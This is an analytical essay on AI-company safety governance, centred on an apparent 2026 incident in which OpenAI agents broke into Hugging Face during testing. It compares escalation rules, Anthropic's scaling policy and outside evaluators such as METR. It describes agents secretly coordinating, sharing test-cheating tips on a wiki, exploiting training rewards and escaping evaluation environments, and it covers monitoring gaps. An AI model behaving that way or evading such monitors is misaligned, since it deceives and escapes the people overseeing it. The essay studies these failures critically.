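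OpenAI's account of the early warnings has had little outside checking. Forlini (2026), in *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face*, reports that OpenAI asked two outside research groups, METR and Redwood Research, to examine only the events of 7 to 13 July. Their review therefore doesn't cover the signs that staff missed in May, in June and on 5 July. OpenAI says it is still reviewing how it handled those weeks.

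A third group may also have had an early warning. According to *OpenAI's AI agents secretly used a German wiki website* (Nolan, 2026), agents from OpenAI spent about two months posting on a little-used German programming wiki, where they shared tips for cheating on tests. Independent researchers found that the posts stopped abruptly after visits from addresses linked to OpenAI, and concluded that staff had probably found out and shut the agents down. Reuters reported that unnamed employees had known for weeks and that executives had pressed them to keep quiet. OpenAI denied that its lawyers had pressured anyone, but did not say when it had learned of the posts. The wiki's moderators were deleting pages in June. If OpenAI's staff stepped in around then, they had seen agents coordinating in public before the decision to resume testing in July.

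### A signal that did not cross between teams

OpenAI writes in *The Hugging Face incident and other third-party impact from misaligned models* that it at first understood the incident mainly as a security issue. It only later saw the cause as misalignment, meaning that a model pursues aims its makers did not intend. How an incident is classified affects which team responds. Security responders find and close the vulnerability, while alignment researchers investigate why training produced a model that looks for vulnerabilities. On 5 July OpenAI needed both kinds of work but got only the security response.

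The company later found that training had rewarded some of the behavior. So the July repair fits fairly well with what Conway's law predicted about AI companies. The problem lay between the work of different groups, and the response staff could make the first fix without the people who had trained the model.

An end-to-end team might have done better because its leader would have been in charge of both the training, where the behavior first appeared, and the evaluation, where it escalated. Even an informal remark in May could have been enough for that leader to recognize the damage in July as the result of the same behavior. But more than one model was involved, and a company with several end-to-end teams would have split the evidence among them. Such teams also rarely have their own security responders, so the June alert would probably still have gone to a central on-call desk.

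A functional organization has more boundaries where a warning can get lost, so structural secrecy should be worst there, but it also has specialists. The security staff linked the June alert to the agents' messages, whereas a model team without their expertise might have seen only a slow server. Forlini points out, however, that OpenAI's monitoring never alerted the researchers running the evaluation.

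With a separate safety team, an employee who sees a model do something strange at least knows where to report it, and someone on that team could have compared the May and June observations. This depends on people reporting things that look minor. OpenAI describes cheating by models as a common problem in training and says it finds and patches most cases, so the team in May may well have thought this was a routine one. The on-call desk was also a central group responsible for handling alarms, and the information went no further.

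Staff not bothering to report what they notice is a problem in all three arrangements, and only a rule about what they must report deals with it directly. Of the three, a separate team seems most likely to have connected the observations, because it would have had an ongoing reason to collect them from several projects.

The June decision also shows how formal and real authority can differ. The on-call staff only advised that the run could continue, but OpenAI does not mention anyone who considered the question after them, so in practice they decided it. They had less information about the model than its trainers and less power to delay the tests than an executive.

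### A warning that executives overruled

Two employees warned top executives in writing that OpenAI was not properly monitoring its newest models during testing, according to a New York Times investigation republished by The Straits Times as *OpenAI ignored employees who warned it wasn’t doing enough about security* (2026). Executives told them that the tests had to move as quickly as possible so that the models could come out on time.

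The emails, which the reporters saw, are better evidence of a clear early warning than the employees' later memories of the Slack discussion about GPT-4o. OpenAI says it is committed to safety and acts promptly when people report problems. The headline's word "ignored" may not be quite right, since the executives gave a reason when they chose an earlier release over better monitoring.

In all three arrangements, teams ultimately report to the same top executives, so moving the two employees to another department would not have changed who answered them, though it might have changed what they could do next. If risky tests had required approval from a separate safety team, that team could have refused to start one without monitoring, and the executives would have had to overrule it openly. The right to approve only launches would not have been enough, because the harm happened during a test.

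Such a right can even make matters worse, because when a model cannot go on sale until the safety tests are finished, each day spent making the tests themselves safer delays the launch. This puts pressure on the testers. At OpenAI, the head of safety systems was responsible for tests of dangerous abilities, so a separate safety team might have been asking for more time to monitor its own work while everyone else waited for its results.

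The leader of an end-to-end team could have moved engineers to monitoring without another department's consent, and would have found it difficult to blame anyone else after a break-in. But the same leader is also responsible for the release date, and an employee needs some courage to tell the boss that the boss's schedule is unsafe. In a functional organization, one manager is responsible for the testers' request for time and another for the release group's deadline. This makes the conflict easier to see, but someone above them has to settle it, and at OpenAI the people at that level had already favored the deadline.

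Requiring the executives to copy their reply to the board's Safety and Security Committee might have mattered more than any of these larger changes. They would have had to defend the trade-off to people who weren't responsible for delivering a launch. They might still have given the same answer, but it would have been harder to give it quickly.

### Monitoring that left out the evaluations

Before the incident, OpenAI had automated monitors that read a model's chain of thought, the reasoning it writes out while working on a task. They covered many of its largest training runs and most of its staff's use of coding agents, but not the evaluations that led to the break-in. OpenAI estimates that its current monitors would have alerted the security team more than a day before the models got into Hugging Face. That estimate is probably a little generous, because staff have since improved the monitors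 using what they learned from the incident. But a weaker monitor would still have had several days of unusual activity to detect.

OpenAI had a good reason to turn off some protections, because an evaluation of hacking ability is meant to measure the most a model can do, and a filter that blocks hacking would make the result too low. That reason does not apply to a monitor that only observes the model and alerts a person. WIRED found OpenAI's report less clear about these gaps in oversight than about the guardrails it had disabled on purpose. The extra computing power that monitoring requires may have been a factor. The people who protected the products may also have been thinking about customers, while the people who ran the evaluations trusted the test environment to contain the model.

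The same model had a monitor when a colleague used it to write code but none when it was practising attacks. That would be a typical gap in a functional organization, where each group could say that it had protected its own area. A leader responsible for the model from end to end would be better placed to notice the gap, but might decide, given the cost of monitoring, that a sealed environment was enough protection. A small model team would also find it hard to build monitors as good as those of a specialist group that serves the whole company.

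A separate safety team could insist on monitoring even for teams that would rather save the money, but it would first have to know which evaluations were running, and research groups start new ones all the time. OpenAI now partly avoids this difficulty by requiring monitoring whenever a model at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol is trained with reinforcement learning or uses tools in an evaluation. For models in Astra's class, the requirement extends to all tool use. Since the rule depends on the model's capability, it applies no matter which team runs the work or who that team reports to.

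If the two employees' emails were about these evaluations, or similar ones, then OpenAI's leaders knew about the monitoring gap and accepted it. In that case, better information would not have changed their choice, and the monitoring failure was a second result of the decision to keep to the release date.

### OpenAI's new rules on escalation

OpenAI is adding a protocol for misaligned behavior to its existing incident response plan. The protocol will grade events by severity and specify which ones staff must escalate to someone with the power to act. Examples include unauthorized coordination between agents and attempts to get around boundaries. The protocol will also specify which teams must respond and who may pause a run, isolate systems, notify affected companies and approve a restart.

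The 30-minute rule that OpenAI announced in August would have changed the decision of 27 June if that alert had counted as severe. The on-call staff had established that the activity was real but thought it did not justify stopping. Now a run may continue only if the alert is a false alarm, even if staff believe the misbehavior is harmless. The rule still depends on somebody deciding in advance that agents leaving each other notes is serious, and the people who saw it in June evidently did not think it was.

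On 19 July, about five and a half hours passed between the security alert and when responders began stopping the evaluations. OpenAI now aims to notify people within 30 minutes after a monitor detects a concern, and allows another 30 minutes to rule out a false alarm, for a total of about an hour. The company is also building tools that can halt a type of evaluation everywhere at once, and a system that ends a test if nobody responds to the alert. In the long run, it wants severe alerts to trigger a shutdown without any human decision, which would spare on-call staff from having to stop a colleague's expensive run during the night.

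It is less certain that the new rules would have prevented the restart on 7 July. OpenAI promises to clarify who may approve a restart, but has not published a name or job title. The approver would have read that the response team had closed the known holes, and would quite possibly have approved it. The list of teams that must join a response could have helped more, because an alignment researcher taking part on 5 July might have asked what the agents had been doing in that service and whether anyone had seen this before.

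The published rules offer little to the two employees who wrote to the executives. They complained about a general lack of monitoring rather than a particular event, so there was no incident to grade. Their complaint had also already reached the highest level of management, so it could not be escalated further there. The Safety Advisory Group or the board's committee could ask for a way to hear such complaints directly. IANS's *OpenAI's Postmortem Recasts the Hugging Face Breach as an Incident Response Failure* (2026) reports that the firm's security experts still saw open questions about which governance structures the industry should adopt.

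### Release pressure as a rival explanation

Perhaps OpenAI was in such a hurry that it would have missed the signs under any organizational structure. The executives' reply to the two employees is the most direct evidence for this view. WIRED also reports that OpenAI had failed to put long-established network security measures in place, and that the incident led the company to reassess its safety culture. Jake Williams, a security researcher the magazine interviewed, asked why OpenAI had not been monitoring these tests long before anything got out. David Robinson's complaint about sprints from one launch to the next also supports this view.

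The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI, set up by the United Nations, reached a partly similar conclusion. In *Key Risk Factors for AI Loss of Control Came Together in 2026* (2026), which announced its first brief, the panel says the immediate lesson is that OpenAI had overlooked basic cybersecurity practices and that safeguards are falling behind abilities. But the 40 experts were more worried about training methods that can lead agents to adopt goals of their own and hide what they do. "This is not only a question of speed," they write. If they are right, a slower release schedule would have given OpenAI more time to notice the behavior but would not have removed its cause.

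Tucker, Dignum and Ericson (2026), in *The UN's AI Panel Sees Misalignment. We See Corporate (Mis)Behavior*, object that the panel treats a failure of corporate oversight as a technical puzzle. They would rather ask who built the system and what incentives its builders had to secure it properly. Their point about incentives fits the emails well but the missed signals less well, because nobody had to postpone a launch to tell Stuckey's staff about the messages. The panel's brief is also less one-sided than they suggest, since a passage they quote from it attributes the models' behavior to "deliberate corporate choices about training, evaluation and deployment".

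The simplest version of the pressure argument has a further problem, because the model that did most of the damage was a research prototype that OpenAI never intended to release. No launch date depended on its results. GPT-5.6 Sol, which OpenAI did release, played a smaller part. Pressure could still have had an indirect effect. A company used to testing quickly will probably test its prototypes the same way, and on-call staff who know that stopping a run is unpopular will look for reasons to let it continue.

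Anthropic and Meta both said in the following weeks that their models had hacked real systems during testing, according to Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026), and WIRED mentions a similar episode at the Chinese company Moonshot. If companies with different reporting lines all let models escape their tests, the cause is more likely to be something they share, such as competition or the ability of the new models, than how they are organized. Organizational structure is more likely to have affected whether staff at those companies also saw early signs, and whom they told if they did.

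At OpenAI, pressure better explains why the warning was overruled, while structure better explains why the signal was lost. Either could explain the monitoring gap, depending on what the executives knew, which official inquiries may establish. Nguyen, Meyer and colleagues (2026), in *Don’t Let ‘Misaligned’ and ‘Rogue’ Agents Obscure Corporate Accountability*, list a Senate subcommittee, the Federal Trade Commission and several state attorneys general among those investigating the incident. They warn that investigators who focus on the models' behavior and neglect management's decisions risk building the company's defense for it. The useful documents would be the on-call notes from 27 June, the approval to resume testing on 7 July, and the rest of the correspondence with the two employees.

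## Anthropic: named decision-makers and outside evaluators

OpenAI has not said who approved the restart of its tests on 7 July 2026, four days before its models began to break into Hugging Face. Anthropic states in advance that its most serious safety decisions need approval from its chief executive, Dario Amodei, and its Responsible Scaling Officer. It has also let outside evaluators work in its offices with access to much of what its own safety staff can see.

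### Who writes, reviews and approves

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) is its safety framework for catastrophic risks, such as biological weapons, sabotage by AI systems and AI that takes over AI research. Anthropic published the original in September 2023 and had revised it eight times by 8 July 2026, when version 3.4 took effect. Anthropic bases the main decisions under the policy on a Risk Report, which it publishes every three to six months.

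| Step | Who acts | What they do |
|---|---|---|
| Drafting | Anthropic's own subject experts | Assess the risks and write the report |
| Review | Other staff, usually with some trusted outsiders | Look for weak methods, gaps and missing evidence |
| Approval | The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer | Decide whether the assessment is adequate and whether development and deployment plans go ahead |
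| Notification | The board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust | Receive the decision, the report and the internal criticism |
| Outside review, in some cases | Reviewers whom the Trust has approved | Publish a commentary, which Anthropic asks for within 30 days |

The officer therefore has a right to approve, which OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group lacks. The officer also approves individual decisions on developing or deploying a model, checks major contracts against the policy, receives complaints about breaches and decides how to interpret the rules. Anthropic doesn't explain what happens if the officer and the chief executive disagree, or who can dismiss the officer. If Amodei can, the officer's position is similar to Ines's in the version of the Thursday launch example where she has the right to approve but reports to the person who wants to launch.

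Anthropic created the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a group of trustees with no financial stake in the company, to choose some of its directors. The board and the Trust normally hear about a Risk Report after the chief executive and the officer have approved it. Unlike OpenAI's framework, Anthropic's policy has no rule that lets the board reverse a decision, although a board can usually overrule or replace its chief executive anyway. The board and the Trust receive the internal criticism along with the report, so a junior researcher's objection can reach them in writing without a manager first deciding whether it is important enough to pass on.

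Both bodies must approve a Risk Report when Anthropic's case for going ahead depends heavily on what it calls marginal risk, the argument that its models add little to the danger from other companies' models. Thompson rejected a version of this argument as an excuse for individual officials. Anthropic accepts it but requires more people to approve the report. The rule is weaker because the people who write and approve the report probably also judge how much their case depends on the argument.

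In October 2024, Anthropic gave the officer's job to Jared Kaplan, a cofounder and its chief science officer. He took over from Sam McCandlish, another cofounder, who was chief technology officer. The policy doesn't require the officer to be independent of research, and neither man was. A chief science officer is likely to understand a new model better than a compliance lawyer would, but a delay would also hold up his own work. OpenAI accepted a similar trade-off when it made one vice president responsible for both research and safety, though Anthropic at least has a written requirement for the officer's approval.

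The policy also lets staff report possible breaches anonymously, and at least one of the executives who receive these reports must not work under the officer. Complaints about the officer also go to a board member, and the board gets a summary of all reports every quarter. The two OpenAI employees who complained to executives about monitoring might have got further with such a system, but only if they could show that the missing monitoring broke the policy. Anthropic promises to keep to the safeguards it describes in a Risk Report or to disclose noteworthy changes, so a complaint that a described safeguard was never put in place would probably count, but a complaint that the described safeguards were too weak might not.

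### Where the alignment staff sit

Anthropic names the two people at the top of the process but is much less specific about the people who do the assessments. The policy calls them "internal subject matter experts" and doesn't mention their department or manager. Readers can't tell whether the staff who judge a model's alignment report to the leaders of pretraining or post-training, or to neither. Anthropic also doesn't specify who controls the evidence that reaches the two decision-makers.

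Anthropic's "eyes on everything" plan could make this matter less. The company wants to collect records of all critical AI development work in one place and have AI search them for security threats, suspicious behavior by people or models, and training data or methods that conflict with the published principles for its models. If the system works and somebody reads its alerts, a safety reviewer could find a mistake in a training run even if the training team hadn't noticed it or had thought it too small to report. At OpenAI, such a system might have connected the agents' messages in May and June with the damaged service in July.

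There is also a hint that alignment and capabilities researchers are closely connected. A commenter on *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026) reads an essay by Amodei as announcing that Anthropic is moving a significant number of researchers from capabilities to alignment and safety. A company can do this quickly only if the two kinds of work need similar skills and both groups share a leader who can reassign people. That leader could presumably also move them back.

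### From fixed thresholds to written judgments

Until February 2026, Anthropic's policy depended more on fixed rules. The 2025 version of its *Responsible Scaling Policy* allowed the company to deploy a model if its abilities were far enough below certain thresholds, or if it had passed a threshold and the required safeguards were in place. If the safeguards weren't ready, Anthropic had to reduce the risk to an acceptable level in the meantime.

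Version 3.0 replaced this with a distinction between what Anthropic will do by itself and what it thinks the whole industry should do. Anthropic dropped its promise to keep its own models' risk acceptable whatever its competitors did. It argued that if careful developers stop while careless ones continue, the careless ones will set the pace and the others will lose their ability to do safety research. Anthropic now promises to delay a model that could automate AI research if it has either clear evidence that nobody else will soon have such a model or strong evidence that every competitor with one has contained the risk. Usually, neither condition will be easy to establish.

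This moved authority upward. With a fixed threshold, whoever ran the decisive test had considerable authority, because a high enough score triggered the safeguards. Now the chief executive and the officer weigh risks against benefits and explain their reasoning. But the older system was already becoming less automatic. On 10 February, two weeks before the rewrite, Anthropic announced that Claude Opus 4.6 had not crossed its threshold for automated AI research, and admitted that ruling this out required judgments that were "more subjective than we would like". The threshold offered little protection because the people it was supposed to bind had to estimate whether they had crossed it.

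Later versions gave some of the control to the Trust. Since April 2026, it has been able to demand an outside review of a Risk Report, and it must approve the reviewers. Until July, Anthropic shared unredacted reports with all staff who had regular clearance. It now promises them to at least 200 employees, and the rest get a version with a few passages removed. This makes leaks less likely, but fewer people can notice if a report is wrong about their own work.

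### What reviewers learn too late

Anthropic publishes some of its analysis of internal deployment after the deployment has begun. When it determines that a model in use by its own staff could pose much greater risks from misalignment or automated research than earlier models, it has 30 days to publish an analysis. In its next Risk Report, it must also discuss whether such deployment decisions still seem reasonable. This is useful for learning, but by then staff may have been using the model for weeks to write code for its successor.

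Outside reviewers come in even later. METR, a non-profit that evaluates frontier models, examined the part of Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report that dealt with automated research. The review covered the models Anthropic had on 15 July. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), published on 5 November, METR agreed that the catastrophic risk from these models had been low, but thought it plausible that they had already crossed an early warning threshold. This disagreement became public almost four months after 15 July, so at best it could improve the next decision.

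In an older case, from its first year under the policy, Anthropic ran some evaluations without basic techniques for getting the best performance out of a model, such as letting it reason step by step or taking the best of several attempts. Leaving these out can make a model look less dangerous than it is. The internal report on the model's capabilities mentioned the limitation, but apparently nobody was responsible for acting on it. Anthropic started tracking such gaps systematically only after a later review of how well it had followed its own rules. It considered the effect on safety minimal.

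An approval process therefore needs time between when a model is ready and when people start relying on it. Anthropic introduced such an interval in November 2026.

### Amodei's decisions in November 2026

On 30 November, Amodei announced three restrictions in an essay, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*. Each applies at a different stage of a model's development.

Anthropic delayed the pretraining of its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January. Amodei wrote that the company had decided to require better security and alignment than it had at the time, and needed the weeks mainly to protect the model's weights and improve its alignment. He would extend the delay if necessary, according to *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay* (Lotz, 2026). The company also paused the general release of new frontier models until its filters against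 misuse improve.

As an experiment, Anthropic will also wait 14 days after training any model that "advances the frontier" before using it in research meant to make future models more capable. The wait applies only to this internal use, not to public release. Amodei described it as a small step towards a speed limit on AI that improves itself without human guidance. It gives safety staff two weeks to study the new model before it starts to influence its successor, which is enough time to repeat existing tests but probably too little to invent a test for a danger nobody expected.

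Amodei stressed that no incident, or credible concern about one, had caused the pretraining delay, whereas OpenAI's August pause followed a break-in. The difference is a little smaller than it sounds, because by November Anthropic had had reasons to be careful for several months. Cotra (2026) noted in September, in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, that Anthropic, like OpenAI, had reported slowing its reinforcement learning to improve safety after a series of misalignment incidents across the industry.

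Forecasters at the AI Futures Project, a research group, estimated in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"* that the six-week training delay would postpone dangerous capabilities by a median of two to three days. Amodei called six weeks "very substantial" in a race where the American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. Both can be right, because Anthropic may lose much of its lead without the field slowing down. Anthropic's smaller experiments also continue during the delay, so its researchers will start the run in January knowing more than they did in November. If the forecasters are roughly right, the delay is useful mainly for the work staff do during it, such as making the model's weights harder to steal, which makes the model safer regardless of timing.

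### If Amodei had not decided

Under the policy, the officer has the best claim to have made these decisions in Amodei's place. The officer has the power to approve deployment, and so could have refused to release a model. The officer's authority over pretraining is less certain. The officer approves "relevant" development decisions on the basis of risk assessments, but a Risk Report covers models that exist, and nobody can test a model before its training has begun. To stop the run, the officer would have had to base the case on the previous model and the company's security.

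By Amodei's account, Anthropic delayed the run to meet a higher standard than the one it had. An officer who only checks whether the company meets its present standard would have had no grounds to refuse the run. Raising the standard takes someone who can propose a new one and has the authority to make the research teams accept the delays it causes.

If the board had known enough, it could have used its ordinary power over a chief executive to tell Amodei to wait. The Trust, which had weaker powers, could have demanded an outside review, or refused its approval if Anthropic's case rested on marginal risk. Neither body can easily make the 14-day wait permanent by itself, because under the policy the chief executive and the officer propose changes and the board approves them after consulting the Trust.

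So the three restrictions depend largely on one person's judgment. This helps when that person is worried about the risks, since he can act without a long negotiation. But Anthropic had gone public less than two weeks before the essay, and its shareholders may come to prefer a chief executive who interprets the same evidence differently. A successor could end the 14-day wait without breaking the July version of the policy, which doesn't mention it.

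Amodei seems to see this problem. In the same essay, he called for legislation requiring risk assessments, audits, embedded evaluators and limits on speed.

### METR inside Anthropic

In September, Amodei committed Anthropic to giving outside evaluators lasting, employee-like access. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced on 15 October that a team from METR had started to receive it. Anthropic gives the team's six members computers and a place to work, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026). 春夏冬's *アンソロピック、第三者評価機関METRの6人に社員並みの社内権限* (2026) reports that they can use internal tools and systems almost as freely as the company's own risk assessment team.

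This kind of access changes what a reviewer can know. When METR reviewed the February 2026 Risk Report, it worked mostly from material Anthropic had selected. METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* lists a version of the report that included five passages the public could not read, a draft of an internal review, and answers to more than two dozen questions. A reviewer who relies mostly on selected material can catch bad reasoning but will probably miss a fact that no one has mentioned.

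For its next study, METR had staff working at Anthropic from 12 August to 29 October, equivalent to about two and a half full-time people. They held about fifteen interviews and examined internal data on test scores, computing power, staff numbers and the use of AI, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). METR took no payment, though Anthropic provided free use of its models for the work.

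METR concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models' abilities on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it did between March 2024 and October 2025. METR would not have been surprised by a multiple as low as 1.3 or as high as 3. It guessed that AI accounted for most of the acceleration, perhaps 80%.

These numbers are very close to a threshold in Anthropic's own policy. The company treats AI research as dramatically accelerated if overall progress is twice as fast as it was before AI contributed much, if automation is plausibly a substantial cause, and if the trend seems likely to lead to still faster progress. METR's estimate is uncertain, covers only some kinds of task and doesn't establish whether the last condition is met. But if Anthropic concludes that a model has reached the threshold, it must get an outside review of any Risk Report on that model with important passages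 removed. Anthropic rewrote the definition in April and again in July and says it is hard to make precise. The chief executive and the officer propose such changes and also approve the Risk Reports that apply them.

### What METR can publish

*Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic* (Boero, 2026) reported that Anthropic cannot veto METR's conclusions. Anthropic can, however, require METR to leave out information. For the study of accelerating research, it could remove anything that wasn't already public. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) states that Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative. Anthropic explained that this evidence could help other developers move faster. METR could disclose that Anthropic had made redactions and whether its own findings depended on them, and it published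 a table of the important evidence it could and could not discuss.

Readers thus learn what METR thinks and roughly how much is missing, but have to trust METR for the rest. The chair of a British parliamentary committee wrote to Anthropic about the redactions. White (2026), Anthropic's head for the UK and Ireland, replied on 4 December that the company could not give the committee the full report or the missing information. She accepted that this "makes it hard for others to verify METR's work" and called it a trade-off that Anthropic continues to assess.

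The secrecy has a reasonable purpose. If Anthropic has found a way to speed up AI research, publishing it would help every competitor do the same, including those with weaker safeguards. But that reason hardly applies to a parliamentary committee that could read the report in confidence. Anthropic also gains commercially from the secrecy, so an outsider can't tell how much of it serves safety.

Cotra values outside evaluators but thinks it is too early to talk of auditing, because companies don't yet make standardized claims about risk that anyone could cleanly confirm or refute. There is no settled way to measure whether a model would try to escape human control, and a model may have learned in training to do well on the available tests. She would rather the evidence be public so that many researchers can argue about it. Outsiders also can't repeat a test whose data Anthropic has removed,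 and Irene Solaiman, the policy chief at Hugging Face, has said that evaluators need expertise and repeatable tests as well as access.

A month before Anthropic announced the arrangement, Gyges (2026) argued in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* that it is not, because METR has too few staff, Anthropic can revoke any authority it grants, and the two organizations are too close socially. METR has disclosed that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies, and that it works from a research center that also hosts some of them. Gyges points out that a financial auditor would have to withdraw from a case over some relationships of this kind.

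Anthropic's policy has conflict-of-interest rules for formal reviewers of its Risk Reports. Reviewers may not have a financial interest in the company, or be related to, live with or be in a relationship with an employee. They may be friends with employees, which is hard to avoid in a field where people have often worked together. METR was willing to disagree about the July models and to publicize the redactions, which suggests that its ties haven't silenced it. Gyges's point about authority is stronger, because it applies however well METR behaves.

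### OpenAI's four assessors

OpenAI followed in mid-November with *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, which announced agreements with four organizations. One of them, METR, now works inside both companies.

| | Anthropic | OpenAI |
|---|---|---|
| Embedded evaluators | METR, with six staff | Apollo Research, Goodfire, METR and Transluce |
| Access | Similar to that of an employee | Within a scope agreed with each organization |
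| Publication | No company veto | Independent publication |
| What the company may do | Require redactions | Redact confidential information and request delays |
| Announced right to stop a model | None | None |

Four organizations with different methods are less likely to overlook a problem than one is. Goodfire, for example, specializes in examining models' internals, while METR is best known for measuring how well models carry out long tasks. But an assessor with an agreed scope may never see the area where a problem starts. The Hugging Face incident began in evaluations that OpenAI's own monitors did not cover, and an assessor assigned to the company's products would have had no reason to look there. METR's broader access at Anthropic is better suited to finding problems that no single team covers, though six people can't follow everything in a company of that size.

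OpenAI's right to ask for a delay could also matter more than its right to redact. The board can still get a warning from a redacted report before a launch, but even a complete report would be too late a month afterward.

### Whether the evaluators can stop anything

Neither company has announced that its evaluators may halt a training run, a test or a release. They can observe and report, but someone else has to act. At Anthropic, that is first the chief executive and the officer, then the board and the Trust. Even the formal outside review of a Risk Report normally starts after approval. Reviewers receive the report within a week of the board and the Trust and have 30 days to respond. Anthropic hopes eventually to complete this review before the board and the Trust consider the report, but the chief executive and the officer would still have made their decision first.

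The ability to report has some value. An engineer who knows that METR will read the test records has a reason to write down four odd trials instead of omitting them as noise. An executive who overrules a warning must expect the public to hear about it, if only in outline. METR's review of the February Risk Report also seems to have had some effect, though it had no formal power. In May, METR (2026) published an updated version of that review and expected Anthropic to revise the public report along the lines it described.

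But this influence works best on a company that cares about its reputation for safety and has time to listen. A company in a hurry can publish the criticism and launch anyway. It could also end the evaluators' access. No announced rule prohibits this, though people would notice. New legal duties to undergo audits may make that harder.

Anthropic could give METR more influence without giving it a veto by tying the 14-day wait to METR's work. The wait would begin when METR's staff received the new model and end only after they had sent their first findings to the officer and the Trust. Amodei could still go ahead against their advice, but he would have to read it first.

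## Google and Meta: bringing research and product groups together

Before ChatGPT appeared in late 2022, Google and Meta already had billions of users, and both kept their AI researchers apart from the people who made their products. A new model reached the public only if a product group wanted it and accepted the risk. After ChatGPT, both companies found this too slow and combined research and product work in several steps. This also changed who could object to a release and whom they could take the objection to.

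### Google puts its models under one leader

| Date | Models and products | Safety and responsibility staff |
|---|---|---|
| April 2023 | Google merges its Brain laboratory with DeepMind | Responsible-AI research stays in Google Research |
| April 2024 | The other teams that build models join DeepMind | Some responsible-AI teams follow them, and others join the central Trust and Safety team |
| October 2024 | The Gemini app team joins DeepMind | – |
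| August 2026 | Koray Kavukcuoglu takes charge of models, research and the app | – |
| September 2026 | – | A responsibility team of about 90 leaves DeepMind for global affairs |

Google bought DeepMind, a London laboratory, in 2014 and left it fairly independent. In *Google DeepMind*, Sundar Pichai and DeepMind cofounder Demis Hassabis announced the laboratory's merger with Google Brain as a way to build more capable systems "more safely and responsibly". Hassabis ran the new unit, while responsible-AI research reported to a different executive in Google Research.

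A year later Sundar Pichai, Google's chief executive, moved some of those researchers into DeepMind "to be closer to where the models are built and scaled". OpenAI gave much the same reason for putting its safety teams under a research executive in 2026. In his memo, *Building for our AI future*, Pichai also wrote that Google was standardizing its launch requirements for AI features, which had presumably differed from product to product. DeepMind would also give other departments a single point of access to its models. DeepMind therefore builds Gemini, and many other departments, such as Search and Cloud, release it in their own products. A fault in the model's weights reaches all of those products, and each department has to decide whether its own filters are good enough.

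Work on Gemini was still partly divided by function, with separate leads for pretraining and post-training. Sebastian Borgeaud, for instance, was a pretraining lead for Gemini 3. Jeff Dean, Oriol Vinyals and Noam Shazeer were above them as technical leaders for the whole model, and could in principle trace a fault from one stage to the other. Shazeer went to OpenAI in June 2026. In August, *Demis Hassabis steps down from Google DeepMind CEO role* (Nolan, 2026) reported that Dean and Vinyals were leaving to start a company.

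The Decoder's *Google restructures AI efforts, moves Gemini back to DeepMind* reported that the team behind the Gemini app would join DeepMind next. Hassabis was then responsible for both the model and its best-known product, although Search and Cloud remained outside it.

Hassabis gave up daily management in August 2026. According to Pichai and Hassabis (2026), in *The next chapter of our AI momentum*, Kavukcuoglu now oversees Gemini's development, frontier research, and the app and developer teams, and reports to Pichai. Reuters (2025), in *Google names insider Kavukcuoglu to lead AI-powered product development*, reported that he already reported directly to Pichai from June 2025 in a second job as chief AI architect. Three DeepMind engineers told Nolan (2026), in *How stalled models, missed deadlines, and staff burnout led to the unraveling*, that the laboratory was losing some of its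 independence. Google disputed this and said DeepMind would keep separate leadership and research autonomy.

Google now has close to an end-to-end organization for the Gemini app. If a tester finds that the model encourages delusions, Kavukcuoglu can order a change to the training or the app, or delay the release of both the model and the app. He is also the person Pichai will ask when a model is late. Gemini 3.5 Pro had missed three release dates by August, and one engineer described working 60-hour weeks for a long time.

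### The responsibility team goes the other way

Within weeks of Kavukcuoglu's promotion, Google decided to move a team of about 90 people out of DeepMind and into global affairs, its lobbying and public policy division. Blueprint for Free Speech's *Google shakeup sparks fears over AI safety* summarizes the Wall Street Journal's report on an internal email and staff discussions. The team tested models for nuclear, biological and chemical risks and studied how chatbots affect people psychologically. Some members feared they would lose access to the work of Gemini's developers and might then not know what to test for. Google refused several members' requests to transfer to research teams that were staying in DeepMind.

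Google replied that many of its teams work on safety, and that bringing its responsibility teams closer together would strengthen their ability to "inform safety for our models and products". In 2024 it had moved people closer to the model builders for a similar purpose. Both moves can make sense if they involved different people or if Google learned something in between, but it can't get the full benefit of both arrangements with the same team.

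The move does make the 90 people a separate safety team, since they no longer report through the leader who builds Gemini. Critics of OpenAI's reorganization wanted this kind of separation. Yet the Google staff who got it worried that they would become less independent, as DIGITIMES's *Google moves AI safety team into global affairs in DeepMind overhaul* (2026) also reports. Their new division has its own interest in the results, because it has to defend the company to governments. A finding that Gemini helps with chemical weapons could disrupt Kavukcuoglu's schedule, but it could also weaken a lobbyist's argument to a parliament that no new law is necessary.

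If the team and Gemini's developers disagree about a release, the first executive above both is probably Pichai. This could help with a serious warning, because it has to reach him. Smaller ones may be neglected, since few people want to trouble Google's chief executive over an odd test result, and the team can no longer settle the matter informally with a close colleague.

### Councils and safety cases

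Google relies more on committees than OpenAI or Anthropic does. Google DeepMind's *Responsibility & Safety* page, which predates the summer's changes, describes two. The Responsibility and Safety Council reviews research, projects and collaborations against Google's AI principles. The page describes it as "advising and partnering with" research and product teams, so its role seems to be advisory. The council's co-chairs were Lila Ibrahim, DeepMind's chief operating officer, and Helen King, its vice president for responsibility. The AGI Safety Council, led by cofounder Shane Legg, deals with extreme risks from future systems.

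Google DeepMind has a stronger rule for severe risks. Its *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026), version 3.1, took effect in April and is the fourth version since May 2024. It defines critical capability levels, the points at which a model could cause severe harm unless the company adds safeguards. When a model reaches one, developers write a safety case, an argument that the safeguards have made the risk acceptable. According to ConductAtlas' *Google DeepMind Frontier Safety Framework*, an "appropriate corporate governance body" must approve this case before general availability.

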